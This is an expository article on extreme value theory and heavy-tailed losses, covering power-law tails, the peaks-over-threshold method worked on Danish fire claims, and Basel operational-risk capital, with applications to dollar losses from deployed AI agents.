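# Extreme value theory and heavy-tailed losses from AI deployment

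## Heavy tails and what counts as a loss from AI deployment

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest values of a quantity, such as the worst flood in a century or an insurer's costliest fire. It matters most where a few enormous events make up so much of the total that the average of past losses is a poor guide to the next one. Whether losses from deployed AI systems follow this pattern is an open question, especially for AI agents, which take a general instruction, form a plan and act on it (moving money, changing software, placing orders) with little or no human supervision. Researchers have measured the tails of several related kinds of loss, including fires, bank operational failures and cyber incidents, and found that many are very heavy. Nobody appears to have done the same for the dollar losses that AI agents cause.

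Extreme value theory has roots in the work of Fisher and Tippett about a century ago, but researchers have only recently connected it with AI. *Bridging Heavy Tails and Artificial Intelligence* (de Carvalho and Richards, 2026) introduces a journal issue on methods that combine the two fields, rather than on losses from AI failures.

### Light, heavy and power-law tails

The severity X is the size of a single loss. The survival function S(x) = P(X > x) is the probability that a loss exceeds x, and the tail is the behaviour of S(x) as x grows.

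A tail is light if S(x) falls at least as fast as some exponential curve e^(−tx) with t > 0. The exponential, gamma and normal distributions have light tails. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) points out that any distribution with a fixed maximum does too. Strictly speaking, every real loss is therefore light-tailed, because the amount that can be lost is finite. The distinction between light and heavy tails is still useful when the maximum is far above the losses that a firm or an insurer has to plan for.

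A tail is heavy if S(x) falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx)·S(x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. A lognormal variable, whose logarithm is normally distributed, is heavy-tailed in this sense.

A power-law tail is a heavy tail of a particular form:

S(x) = x^(−α) · L(x)

Here L is a "slowly varying" function, meaning that L(tx)/L(t) approaches 1 as t grows, for any fixed x > 0. In practice L is a correction that hardly matters for very large losses. The exponent α is the tail index, and the larger it is, the faster the tail decays (*Extreme proxies for causal identification*, 2026). With α = 3, a loss ten times as large is a thousand times rarer. With α = 1.2 it is about 16 times rarer, and with α = 0.8 about 6 times.

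If losses ten times larger are only six times rarer, each tenfold step up in size adds more to the average than the step below it, so the average is infinite. The moments of a loss X are the averages of its powers, E[X^m]. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) notes that all moments of a light-tailed loss are finite. For a power-law tail, the moments are finite when m is below α and infinite when m is above it. Newman derives this in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* for the pure power law, where the moment at m = α is also infinite. So the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less, and the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less. The lognormal's moments are all finite, which makes it the usual alternative to a power law when someone fits a curve to losses. The choice between them can decide whether the expected loss is finite.

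When losses have an infinite mean, we can still average a list of past losses, but the result can vary enormously from one list to the next. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) warns that methods built on the mean and variance do not apply where those moments do not exist.

Terminology varies between papers, so published numbers are easy to misread. Many papers report ξ, the shape parameter of the generalized Pareto distribution, which statisticians fit to losses above a high threshold. For a power-law tail, ξ equals 1/α, so a large ξ means a heavy tail. *Box-Cox symmetric distributions and applications to nutritional data* (2016) calls ξ the "tail index" and classifies the lognormal as light-tailed. Newman uses α for the exponent of the probability density, which is one more than the exponent of the survival function. His condition for an infinite mean, "α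 ≤ 2", is therefore the same as α ≤ 1 here.

### A running example in dollars

Suppose that every loss is at least $10,000 and that sizes follow a pure power law, the Pareto distribution:

S(x) = (10,000 / x)^α for x of $10,000 or more

A pure power law is an idealisation, because few real quantities follow one over their whole range, and usually only the upper part fits (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007, *Power-law distributions in empirical data*). The values of α below are illustrations, not estimates for any AI system.

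The mean of a positive quantity is the area under its survival function. Between zero and $10,000 the function equals 1, which contributes $10,000. Above that point the area is the integral of (10,000/x)^α, which comes to 10,000/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1. Adding the two parts gives

mean = 10,000 · α/(α − 1)

For α = 3 the mean is $15,000. For α = 1.2 it is $60,000.

For α = 0.8 the integral has no finite value. Losses up to size M contribute 40,000 · [(M/10,000)^0.2 − 1] dollars to the mean, and this grows without limit as M increases, so the losses above any cutoff can't be ignored. Losses up to $1 million contribute about $60,000, losses up to $1 billion contribute $360,000, and losses up to $1 trillion contribute about $1.55 million.

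A similar calculation gives the share of all losses that comes from the costliest few. Setting S(x) = P shows that the costliest fraction P of losses begins at x = 10,000 · P^(−1/α). Losses above any x contribute x · S(x) · α/(α − 1) to the mean. Dividing by the mean itself leaves (x/10,000)^(1 − α), and putting in the starting point x gives

share of the total = P^((α − 1)/α)

Newman derives the same formula for the share of wealth that the richest people hold. With α = 3, the costliest 1% of losses (P = 0.01) account for 0.01^(2/3), or about 5%, of the total. With α = 1.2, they account for 0.01^(1/6), or about 46%. With α = 0.8, the formula no longer applies, and their share approaches 100% as the number of losses grows.

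The medians are much closer together, at about $12,600, $17,800 and $23,800 for α = 3, 1.2 and 0.8. Someone who looked only at typical incidents would have trouble telling the three cases apart.

All of this depends on the tail of the distribution, not only on its mean. With a mean of $60,000, the probability of a loss above $1 million is about 1 in 17 million under a light-tailed exponential distribution, but about 1 in 250 under the Pareto distribution with α = 1.2.

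### Measured tails and conjectured ones

Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, collect published estimates of α: 0.7 to 1.2 for bank operational losses, 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and around 1 for some fire losses. These are near the running example's values of 0.8 and 1.2 and far from 3. They were looking for examples of infinite-mean models, so their list is not a random sample of loss types. They also concede that one can't be certain from any dataset that an infinite-mean model produced it.

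Whether losses from AI agents are heavy-tailed is only conjecture so far. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for an AI insurance market, and its lead author works at an AI underwriting company. The paper says that the losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling the worst cases. Part of its evidence is that the largest publicly known harms have grown. Its 2022 example is an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy. Its 2025 example is a lawsuit in which a solar company claims that false statements from a search feature cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

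This is weak evidence about α. The largest of n losses from an unchanging power law grows roughly as n^(1/α), so the record rises as incidents accumulate. Trout and colleagues estimate that an index of frontier AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. With α = 1.2, each doubling would raise the typical record by a factor of about 1.8 with no change in the tail. The jump from a refund to tens of millions is much bigger, but it is based on two conspicuous cases, and one of the amounts is a claim in a lawsuit.

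Simulations can show how a premium formula behaves under an assumed tail, but not which tail to assume. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) models firms that suffer AI losses, with a "tail multiplier" as one of the inputs, and the portfolio test in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) runs on synthetic risk scores.

### Expected loss, value at risk and expected shortfall

A firm deciding whether to deploy an agent usually wants the expected loss over a year. If the number of losses N is independent of their sizes, this is frequency times mean severity:

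expected yearly loss = E[N] · E[X]

With 20 losses a year, the expected annual loss in the running example is $300,000 at α = 3 and $1.2 million at α = 1.2. At α = 0.8 it is infinite, and it stays infinite even if better engineering cuts the 20 losses to 10 or to one. Reducing the number of losses is still worth doing, because it lowers the chance of exceeding any given loss.

Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of AI usage fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they call the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Even if the estimate is right, it measures only how often incidents occur, not how severe they are.

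Risk managers therefore look at the tail directly, with two measures. Value at risk (VaR) is a high quantile of loss. The 99% VaR, for example, is the amount that a loss exceeds with probability 1%. Expected shortfall (ES), also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average loss in the cases beyond the VaR. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) defines ES only for losses with a finite mean. For the Pareto distribution, ES is the VaR times α/(α − 1).

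| Single Pareto loss, minimum $10,000 | α = 3 | α = 1.2 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape parameter ξ | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| Median | $12,600 | $17,800 | $23,800 |
| Mean | $15,000 | $60,000 | infinite |
| 99% VaR | $46,000 | $464,000 | $3.2 million |
| ES beyond the 99% VaR | $70,000 | $2.8 million | infinite |

The right-hand column shows the danger of relying on VaR alone. The VaR there is $3.2 million, but the average loss beyond that point is infinite. Even at α = 1.2, losses beyond the VaR average six times the VaR.

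### Four units of loss

So far "a loss" has meant a single draw from a distribution. In practice people count at least four different things under that name:

- One agent action, such as a payment, a deletion or a message to a customer.
- One incident at one organisation, with everything that follows from it there: lost data, downtime, staff time, legal claims.
- One event across many organisations, where a single cause does damage at all of them.
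- One year's total, for a firm or for an insurer's whole book.

Trout and colleagues separate first-party losses, where an agent damages the deploying firm's own systems, data, operations or reputation, from legal liability, where the agent harms someone else who then sues. An incident at one organisation can cause both, so the claims file for one type of policy may record only part of the cost.

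Events that affect many organisations at once are a concern because the market for the underlying models is so concentrated. Trout and colleagues cite a figure of over 80% for the share of deployments that three providers account for, so a defect in one provider's model could affect many firms at the same time. They compare this to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which did not involve AI agents, and put the losses from that outage in the United States at tens of billions of dollars.

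Counting losses by organisation or by event produces different data. Suppose a faulty model update costs 1,000 firms $50,000 each. A database organised by firm records 1,000 losses of ordinary size, while a database organised by event records one loss of $50 million. The total loss is the same, but the two databases will give different tail estimates.

The loss for a larger unit is a random sum of the losses for smaller ones, X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N, where the number of terms N is also random. An incident's loss is the sum of the losses from its actions, and a year's loss is the sum of the losses from its incidents.

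Take first the case where sizes have a power-law tail (or almost any other heavy tail in common use) and the count has a light one. Then for large x

P(total > x) ≈ E[N] · S(x)

Denisov, Foss and Korshunov (2008), in *Asymptotics of randomly stopped sums in the presence of heavy tails*, attribute this to the "principle of one big jump", which says that when a total is huge, the most likely reason is that one term is huge and the rest are ordinary. With 20 losses a year from the running example, the probability that the year's total passes $100 million is about 1 in 3,200 at α = 1.2 and about 1 in 80 at α = 0.8. The total has the same α as a single loss, so in this example an index found for incidents also applies to yearly totals.

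It fails when the count has the heavier tail. Robert and Segers, in *Tails of random sums of a heavy-tailed number of light-tailed terms*, give conditions under which

P(total > x) ≈ P(N > x/μ)

where μ is the mean size of one term. Only the average size matters, and the shape of the tail comes entirely from the count. One of their applications is earthquake insurance, where each claim has a maximum but the number of claims can be enormous.

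An agent could easily produce this pattern. Suppose it sends duplicate payments of at most $200 each until somebody notices, and the number of payments sent by then has a power-law tail with α = 1.2. The total loss per incident then also has a tail with α = 1.2, but analysing a log of single actions would not reveal it, because the log contains no loss above $200. Similarly, if the number of firms affected by an event is heavy-tailed, the event's total loss is heavy-tailed even when each firm's loss is modest.

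If loss sizes and the number of losses are independent and both have power-law tails with finite means, the total's tail index is the smaller of the two, a result that Robert and Segers credit to Stam. Summing independent losses in this way can make the tail heavier but never lighter, because a total of positive losses is at least as large as any one of them. An α estimated from incidents at single organisations is therefore an upper limit on the α of events that hit many organisations, which may be much lower.

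The assumption that the count and the sizes are independent is doubtful, because a single very costly action gets an agent switched off, so large sizes may go with small counts. Robert and Segers do not need this assumption if the tail of the sizes is lighter than that of the count by more than a full power of x. This condition holds easily for payments with a $200 maximum but may not hold for deletions. Their results also assume that the sizes are independent of each other. Firms that share a model provider could badly violate that assumption, because a worse fault would cost every one of them more. Their losses would then not average out, and the total would rise and fall with the severity of the shared fault. The firms' separate everyday incidents provide very little information about that severity.

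## Peaks over threshold worked on Danish fire insurance claims

The running example took α as given, but an analyst has to estimate it from past losses, only a few of which are large. The standard method, peaks over threshold (POT), is to choose a high threshold, discard every loss below it, and fit a curve to the amounts by which the remaining losses exceed it. *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory* (McNeil, 1997) applies this method to large Danish fire insurance claims in enough detail to follow each step. Fires have little in common with software agents, but the Danish record is long and nearly complete, so any problem that appears in it is likely to be worse in sparser data.

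### Two limit theorems

Let M be the largest of n independent losses from the same distribution F. The probability that M is at most x is F(x)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows for any x that a loss can exceed. To get a useful limit, we have to shift and rescale the maximum to (M − d)/c, where c and d depend on n.

By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the rescaled maximum has any limiting distribution at all (other than a constant), that limit must be a generalized extreme value distribution. Apart from a shift and a change of scale, its formula is

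H(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)), or exp(−e^(−x)) when ξ = 0

Hardy and Saunders (2022), in *Extreme Value Theory*, compare this with the central limit theorem, the corresponding result for sums. In their example of exponential losses with a mean of 1, the largest of 100 losses is at most 5 with probability 0.509, and the limit formula gives 0.510.

Fitting a curve to maxima wastes data, because each block of observations contributes only one number. Two huge losses in the same year count as one. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem avoids this by describing every loss above a threshold u. For the same class of distributions, as u rises towards the largest possible loss, the excess over u approaches a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

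P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ), or e^(−y/β) when ξ = 0

Here β is a scale that depends on the threshold, and ξ is the same shape parameter as in the theorem for maxima. Its sign determines the kind of tail:

- If ξ is positive, the loss has a power-law tail with α = 1/ξ.
- If ξ is zero, the excesses become exponential. The normal, gamma and exponential distributions belong here, and so does the lognormal, even though it is heavy-tailed.
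- If ξ is negative, the loss has a finite maximum, and the excess cannot pass −β/ξ.

The theorem holds in the limit and does not specify how high u has to be for a particular dataset. Most of the practical difficulty is in choosing u.

### The Danish data and the mean excess plot

McNeil had 2,156 fire losses above one million Danish kroner from 1980 to 1990, adjusted to 1985 prices. Each figure covers damage to the building and its contents as well as lost profits. The largest was 263 million. (All amounts below are in millions of kroner.)

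His test problem was to price a reinsurance layer that pays the part of any loss between 50 and 200. Only six losses in eleven years fell in that range. Curves fitted to the whole dataset did poorly there. A lognormal had a slightly too thin tail, and an ordinary Pareto overestimated the chance of large losses. Thousands of small claims dominate such fits but contain little information about the large ones.

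To find out where a GPD might fit, McNeil plotted the mean excess, which is the average amount by which losses above a threshold exceed it. If the excesses over u follow a GPD with ξ below 1, then at any higher threshold v

mean excess = (β + ξ(v − u)) / (1 − ξ)

This is a straight line in v. It slopes up for a power law, stays flat for an exponential and slopes down when losses have a maximum. The Danish plot rises throughout and is fairly straight. It becomes straighter above about 10, and perhaps again above 20. McNeil left out the last few points because each was an average of three losses or fewer.

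The mean excess plot has a serious weakness when ξ is 1 or more. The true mean excess is then infinite, but the average of a finite sample is always finite, so the plot still looks ordinary.

### The fit at a threshold of 10

There were 109 losses above 10. McNeil fitted the GPD by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ξ and β that make the observed excesses most probable. He got β = 6.98 and ξ = 0.497, with a standard error of 0.14 for ξ, which corresponds to an α of about 2.0. Moving ξ two standard errors either way gives a range for α of roughly 1.3 to 4.5, so the mean looks finite but the variance could be finite or infinite.

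Multiplying the GPD by the share of losses above the threshold gives the tail of the full distribution. With N losses above u out of n in total,

P(X > x) ≈ (N/n) · (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

Setting this equal to 1 − q and solving for x gives the VaR at level q. The mean excess formula then gives the ES:

VaR = u + (β/ξ) · [((n/N)(1 − q))^(−ξ) − 1]

ES = VaR + (β + ξ(VaR − u)) / (1 − ξ)

In their lecture slides *The Peaks–over–Thresholds (POT) Method*, Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005) apply both formulas to the Danish fit at the 99% level. They count 2,167 losses instead of 2,156, which hardly changes the results. With their count, (n/N)(1 − q) is 0.199, and raising it to the power −0.497 gives 2.23. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by β/ξ, which is 14.0, gives 17.3. Adding the threshold gives a VaR of 27.3. The average overshoot beyond the VaR is (6.98 + 0.497 × 17.3)/0.503, or about 31, so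 the ES is 58.2. Both figures are for a single loss, given that it exceeds one million.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 23.3 to 33.1 for the VaR and from 41.6 to 154.7 for the ES. The ES is much less certain because its formula divides by 1 − ξ, which is close to zero when ξ is near 1.

### What happens when the threshold moves

Ten was one of several reasonable thresholds. The table gives McNeil's estimates for five thresholds, for two altered versions of the data, and for two curves fitted to all 2,156 losses.

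| Fit | Losses used | ξ (standard error) | 99.5% VaR | 99.9% VaR | 99.99% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPD above 3 | 532 | 0.67 (0.07) | 44.0 | 129 | 603 |
| GPD above 4 | 362 | 0.72 (0.09) | 46.3 | 147 | 770 |
| GPD above 5 | 254 | 0.63 (0.10) | 43.4 | 122 | 524 |
| GPD above 10 | 109 | 0.50 (0.14) | 40.4 | 95 | 306 |
| GPD above 20 | 36 | 0.68 (0.28) | 38.4 | 103 | 477 |
| GPD above 10, largest loss removed | 108 | 0.39 (0.13) | 37.1 | 77 | 201 |
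| GPD above 10, a loss of 350 added | 110 | 0.60 (0.15) | 44.2 | 118 | 469 |
| Ordinary Pareto, all data | 2,156 | | 66.0 | 235 | 1,453 |
| Lognormal, all data | 2,156 | | 35.6 | 82 | 239 |

At the 99.5% level, the five thresholds give nearly the same estimate, because the data contain about ten losses that large. At 99.9%, the highest estimate is 55% above the lowest. At 99.99%, the highest is two and a half times the lowest, and we would not expect a record this short to contain even one loss that large.

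ES is even more sensitive to the threshold than VaR. Moving the threshold from 10 to 20 raises the 99.9% VaR by only 8%, from 95 to 103. With the same two fits, the ES formula gives a 99.9% ES of about 190 at the lower threshold and about 310 at the higher one. The fit above 20 uses only 36 losses, so the interval of two standard errors around its estimate of ξ = 0.68 extends past 1, and that fit alone can't rule out an infinite mean.

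A threshold that is too low biases the estimate, because the curve is then fitted partly to ordinary losses, where the theorem doesn't apply. If it is too high, few losses remain and the estimate is noisy. McNeil thought a sensible choice lay between 4 and 10. The expected payout on the 50-to-200 layer, per loss over one million kroner, is 0.24 million with a threshold of 4 and 0.13 million with a threshold of 10. He suggested that a cautious insurer might use 4, but noted that competition favors 10 because it gives a cheaper policy.

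A single observation can change the estimates as much as the choice of threshold does. Discarding the largest fire as an outlier lowers ξ from 0.50 to 0.39 and the 99.9% VaR by about a fifth, from 95 to 77.

With fewer data, a small change in the threshold can change the conclusion. Hardy and Saunders fitted losses from 179 hurricanes and tropical storms in the United States. With a threshold of $20 billion, they estimated ξ = 0.75 and a 99% ES of $230 billion, about two and a half times the largest loss on record. Raising the threshold to $21 billion gave ξ = 1.2, which implies an infinite mean. The standard errors were 0.41 and 0.53, so the two estimates don't really conflict, but reporting only one of them would have been very misleading.

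McNeil concluded that analysts should not fully automate the choice of threshold. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, disagree and offer an algorithm that finds the threshold automatically, partly so that people without training in extreme value theory can use it. An automatic rule makes results repeatable and stops analysts from choosing a threshold because it gives the result they want. It doesn't reduce the uncertainty, because using it still means picking one row of a table like the one above.

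### The Hill estimator

A simpler estimator works directly with α. If losses above u follow a pure power law, then ln(X/u) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. So we can average the logarithms of the k losses above u and take the reciprocal:

estimate of α = k / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)]

This is the Hill estimator. Clauset and colleagues point out that it is the same as the maximum-likelihood estimate for a power law with a known minimum. Its standard error is about α/√k. In the running example, where α = 1.2, an estimate from 144 losses is two standard errors above 1. With 36 losses the standard error is 0.2, so the estimate is only one standard error above 1, which is too close to distinguish a finite mean from an infinite one.

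The Hill estimator does not estimate the scale β and implicitly assumes that β = ξu. The Danish fit violates this assumption, since at a threshold of 10 a pure power law would need β = 4.97 and the fitted value is 6.98. For losses that follow the fitted curve exactly, the Hill estimate of ξ at that threshold would be between 0.50 and 0.70, making the tail look heavier than it is. On the hurricane data, Hardy and Saunders got quite different values from the Hill estimator and the GPD, and considered the Hill values less accurate because the sample had too few large losses.

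In *Discussion of the Danish Data on Large Fire Insurance Losses*, Resnick argued that several other statistical methods and plots support McNeil's conclusions.

### Testing a power law against a lognormal

The formula for fitting a power law returns an α for any list of losses, whether or not a power law describes them well. The traditional check is to plot the survival function on logarithmic axes and look for a straight line. Clauset and colleagues showed that this check is unreliable, because samples of 100 from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential can all look roughly straight. They proposed a three-step procedure.

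1. For each candidate minimum, fit α to the losses above it and measure the largest gap between the fitted cumulative distribution and the observed one (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). Keep the minimum with the smallest gap.
2. Simulate many datasets from the fitted power law, fit each one afresh, and record its gap. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets that fit worse than the real one. If it is 0.1 or less, reject the power law.
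3. Compute the likelihood of the data under the power law and under a rival such as the lognormal, and test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. If it isn't, the data don't favour either.

A high p-value in step 2 is weak support when the sample is small. In simulations with 100 observations or fewer, the average p-value stayed above 0.1 for all three distributions, so the test couldn't reject the power law even when it was false. Step 1, locating the start of the power law, also needs a lot of data. In a deliberately hard test, doing this reliably took about 1,000 observations above the start, while the Danish data have 109 losses above 10.

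The lognormal is especially hard to distinguish from a power law. On logarithmic axes its density is a parabola, but if the distribution is wide, the parabola bends so slowly that part of it looks like a straight line. The lognormal in those simulations had a standard deviation of 2 on the log scale. With unlimited data from it, the Hill estimator would return an α of about 1.0 at a threshold of 15, the lower limit that Clauset and colleagues used in their plot, and about 1.5 at a threshold of 150. Every moment of that distribution is finite, yet at the lower threshold it looks like a power law at the boundary between a finite and an infinite mean. The GPD has the same problem, because a lognormal's ξ is zero only in the limit, and the ξ fitted at practical thresholds can be well above zero.

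It is usually hard to tell a power law from a lognormal in real data. Of the 24 datasets that Clauset and colleagues tested, 17 were consistent with a power law, but they could rule out the lognormal in only one, the sizes of files sent over the web. Their data on American power blackouts are typical of what a risk analyst might have. Of 211 blackouts, 59 were above the fitted minimum. The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.62), but the comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive (p = 0.68).

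Even the fitted exponent depends on the analyst's choices. Newman analysed 11 of the same phenomena as Clauset and colleagues, but their exponents did not always match. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) attributes the mismatches largely to differences in fitting range and in how the estimator was applied.

The choice of curve may matter little within the range of the data, but it can matter more than anything else when extrapolating beyond it. The lognormal and the Pareto that McNeil fitted to the same fire losses differ by a factor of six at the 99.99% level. When statistical tests cannot distinguish between two forms, Clauset and colleagues recommend looking for a mechanism that would favour one.

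### When the assumptions fail

The standard errors above assume that losses are independent. McNeil saw no clustering of large fires in the Danish record, but he thought it possible because destructive fires may be more common in summer and buildings from the same period may share a weakness. If losses are mildly dependent but the series is stationary (its statistical behaviour stays the same over time), Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005) expect in a companion set of slides that the parameter estimates will still converge on the right values. The usual standard errors are then too small, though, because ten fires with a common cause carry less information than ten unrelated ones.

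A changing distribution is a more serious problem. Buildings may get larger and more expensive, or fire safety may improve, and the fitted curve then describes a mixture of past conditions that may no longer exist. If every loss doubles in size, α stays the same but the true VaR doubles, so an estimate from old data is half what it should be. A shifting scale can even produce a heavy tail from light-tailed losses. Suppose losses are exponential in any given year, but their average size varies from year to year. If the reciprocal of that average follows a gamma distribution, the pooled losses exactly follow a GPD with positive ξ. The tail index of the pooled data then reflects how much conditions varied, and is of little use for predicting next year's worst loss if conditions are known. This would be a particular concern with AI agents, since companies often replace the underlying models and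 change the agents' permissions.

The remaining assumption is that the threshold is high enough for the limit theorem to apply. If it is too low, the direction of the error is less predictable. In the Danish data, thresholds of 3 to 5 gave higher estimates of extreme losses than a threshold of 10. McNeil warned that other datasets may behave differently, so a low threshold is not always cautious.

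### Added model risk, and the reply

*The Role of Model Risk in Extreme Value Theory for Capital Adequacy* (Kellner, Rösch and Scheule, 2015) examines how these uncertainties affect the capital that banks hold against market losses. It separates two effects. First-order model risk is error from choosing the wrong model or misestimating its parameters, and extreme value methods had less of it than the alternatives. Second-order model risk is the spread of the resulting VaR and ES estimates, which was wider for extreme value methods because they use only a fraction of the data. In extreme cases, these methods severely underestimated the risk.

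*Extreme value theory has hidden risks, research finds*, a trade-press report on the paper, concluded from this that extreme value theory may involve more model risk than traditional methods. That goes further than the paper's own summary, which describes the methods as better on one kind of risk and worse on the other. But the second-order finding is a problem for a user who has only one dataset, because an estimator that is right on average can still be wrong for a bank whose sample happens to contain no very large loss.

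McNeil had already given the main reply in 1997. Estimating a quantile at or beyond the edge of the data is hard with any method, because every method has to extrapolate. In his table, the lognormal and Pareto distributions fitted to all the data give a 99.9% VaR of 82 and 235, a wider spread than the 95 to 147 he got by moving the GPD's threshold. Another curve might fit the observed fires better, but he would have less confidence in extending it because no theorem supports that choice. Models also disagree outside extreme value theory. *Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2014) found that forecasting models for financial risk give similar readings in calm markets and diverge sharply in a crisis.

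The reply works as a defence of POT against its rivals, but it doesn't make the estimates more precise. McNeil accepted this and wrote that an insurer with too little experience of large losses could decline to cover the layer. He also saw a role for stress scenarios, in which analysts add hypothetical disasters to the historical record and refit the curve.

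## Bank operational losses and models with an infinite mean

An insurer can decline to cover a layer if it distrusts its estimate of the tail, but a bank can't opt out of losses from its own mistakes. Under the Basel II accord of 2004, regulators asked banks to hold capital against these losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic mistakes and damage to reputation.

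Most of the harm a software agent could do inside a firm fits this definition. An agent that pays the wrong supplier, deletes records or falls for a fraudster's instructions is a failed process or system. Earlier forms of automation have caused such losses too. In 2012 an error in an automated trading algorithm cost the broker Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour. *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) uses the case to show how automation lets a minor error grow before anyone can correct it. Regulators also made banks record their operational losses, so researchers have far more data on those losses than on losses from agents.

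### Capital for a one-in-a-thousand year

Basel II offered banks three ways to calculate this capital. *The modelling of operational risk* (Moscadelli, 2004) lists them in order of increasing sensitivity to risk. The simplest took a fixed share of the bank's gross income. The second applied different shares to eight business lines. The third, the Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA), let a bank use its own model, as long as the capital covered the 99.9% VaR of its total yearly loss, which is the level that the total would exceed in one year out of a thousand.

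Banks could divide their losses into as many as 56 cells, one for each combination of eight business lines and seven event types. A typical model then had three steps for each cell.

1. Estimate how often losses occur, usually with a Poisson distribution.
2. Fit a severity distribution to the sizes of past losses.
3. Simulate many years by drawing a number of losses, drawing a size for each and adding them up.

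The bank then combined the cells' losses, using an assumption about how they move together, and found the total that only 0.1% of simulated years exceeded.

Step 2 matters most. *Fundamentals of Extreme Value Theory for OpRisk* describes the lognormal as the most common choice, partly because it is easy to fit, but warns that it may not capture the tail at such high quantiles. Garzon Rozo, Crook and Moreira (2017), in *Modelling Operational Risk using Extreme Value and Skew t copulas*, note that public datasets leave out losses below a minimum size, so a curve fitted to them has to account for the missing losses.

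For heavy-tailed losses there is a shortcut around the simulation. By the principle of one big jump, the yearly total exceeds a large x with probability of about E[N] · S(x). Setting this equal to 0.001 turns the 99.9% VaR of the year into a much higher quantile of a single loss, a reduction that *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) uses. With 20 losses a year, it is the size that one loss in 20,000 exceeds. For the Pareto losses of the running example,

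99.9% yearly loss ≈ 10,000 · 20,000^ξ

The capital is about $38 million at α = 1.2 and $2.4 billion at α = 0.8. A bank with 20 losses a year would need a thousand years to record 20,000, so the estimate is almost entirely extrapolation. Because ξ is an exponent, adding only 0.1 to it multiplies the capital by 2.7. The standard error of ξ in McNeil's main fit to the Danish fire losses was 0.14, and an error of that size would multiply or divide the capital here by four.

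### Moscadelli's estimates

In the summer of 2002, the Basel Committee's Risk Management Group asked banks for data on their operational losses. According to *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, 89 banks reported more than 47,000 losses. Moscadelli, of the Bank of Italy, pooled the losses across banks and used the peaks-over-threshold method to fit a tail to the losses in each of the eight business lines.

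Chen and colleagues report that α was below 1, which implies an infinite mean, in six of the eight business lines, including corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement. The estimates of ξ for those six were 1.01, 1.17, 1.19, 1.22, 1.23 and 1.39. At ξ = 1.39, a loss ten times rarer is about 25 times larger.

The evidence for an infinite mean is weaker than "six out of eight" suggests. Only two of the six estimates of α were significantly below 1 at the 95% level, and a ξ of 1.01 is practically on the boundary. But the other two lines also had heavy tails, with an α of at most about 1.2. All eight tails are close to the boundary, and for most of them we can't tell from the data whether the mean is finite. The difference matters a great deal for the expected loss, which in the running example is $110,000 at α = 1.1, about $1 million at α = 1.01 and infinite at α = 1.

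A simple calculation can produce a distribution with an infinite mean. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) gives the example of dividing 1 by a number picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The result follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1, so its mean is infinite.

### Capital figures when the mean is infinite

In *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006) examined how such models affect the loss distribution approach (LDA), the frequency-and-severity method described above. One difficulty they identified is that a single loss can ruin the bank, however much capital it holds based on the model. At α = 0.8, annual losses that exceed the 99.9% VaR have about a 16% chance of exceeding ten times that amount. In the running example, that would mean losing more than $24 billion with capital of $2.4 billion. At α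 = 3, the chance is roughly 0.1%.

Expected shortfall doesn't help, because it is infinite, and no bank can hold infinite capital. A simulation still gives a finite estimate, because the standard estimator, which *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) sets out, averages the simulated losses beyond the VaR. This estimate keeps growing as the simulation gets longer, which is a warning sign that the true value is infinite. At α = 0.8, simulating ten times as many years typically raises the estimate by a factor of about 1.8.

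Moscadelli suggested using the median shortfall instead, which is the median of the losses beyond the VaR. *A multivariate piecing-together approach with an application to operational loss data* (2012) applied it to a bank with two business lines. The fitted ξ was 0.82 for one and 1.02 for the other, so expected shortfall existed only for the first. In the running example at α = 0.8, a single loss has a 99% VaR of $3.2 million and a median shortfall of $7.5 million. The median shortfall is always finite because it is a VaR at a higher level, here 99.5%. For the same reason, it does not show how large the losses above it could be.

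If losses in a single business line have an infinite mean, the bank's total losses do too. The usual assumption that diversification reduces risk can also fail.

### Pooling and contamination

A fitted ξ above 1 does not prove that any bank's losses have an infinite mean. Nešlehová and colleagues raised other explanations, including data that are contaminated or that pool different kinds of losses.

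Pooling losses across banks could produce a heavy tail in the same way as the shifting scale described for fire losses, except that the scale would vary between banks instead of over time. Suppose each bank's losses are light-tailed but proportional to the bank's size. Firm sizes roughly follow a power law with α near 1, as Chen and colleagues note, so the pooled losses would also have α near 1.

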